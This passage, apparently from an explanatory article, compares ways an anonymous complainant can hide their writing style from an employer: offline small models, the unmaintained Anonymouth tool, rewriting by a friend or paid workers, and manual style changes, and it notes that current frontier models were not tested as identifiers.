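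The small models in Wang's experiments can run offline, provided the writer has a computer the employer doesn't monitor. An older offline program, Anonymouth, suggested which words to use more or less often, but it has been unmaintained for so long that it hardly runs on current systems. A trusted friend could also rewrite the text, but would then know who wrote the complaint. Wang and colleagues cite a 2014 experiment by Almishari and others in which paid workers' rewrites preserved meaning and hid the author better than machine translation did.

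Changing one's writing style manually requires no software and gives no company a copy of the draft. It also hid authorship better than every form of machine translation tested in the replication. None of these studies tested it against a current frontier model, which might still identify the writer from the knowledge and interests the text reveals.
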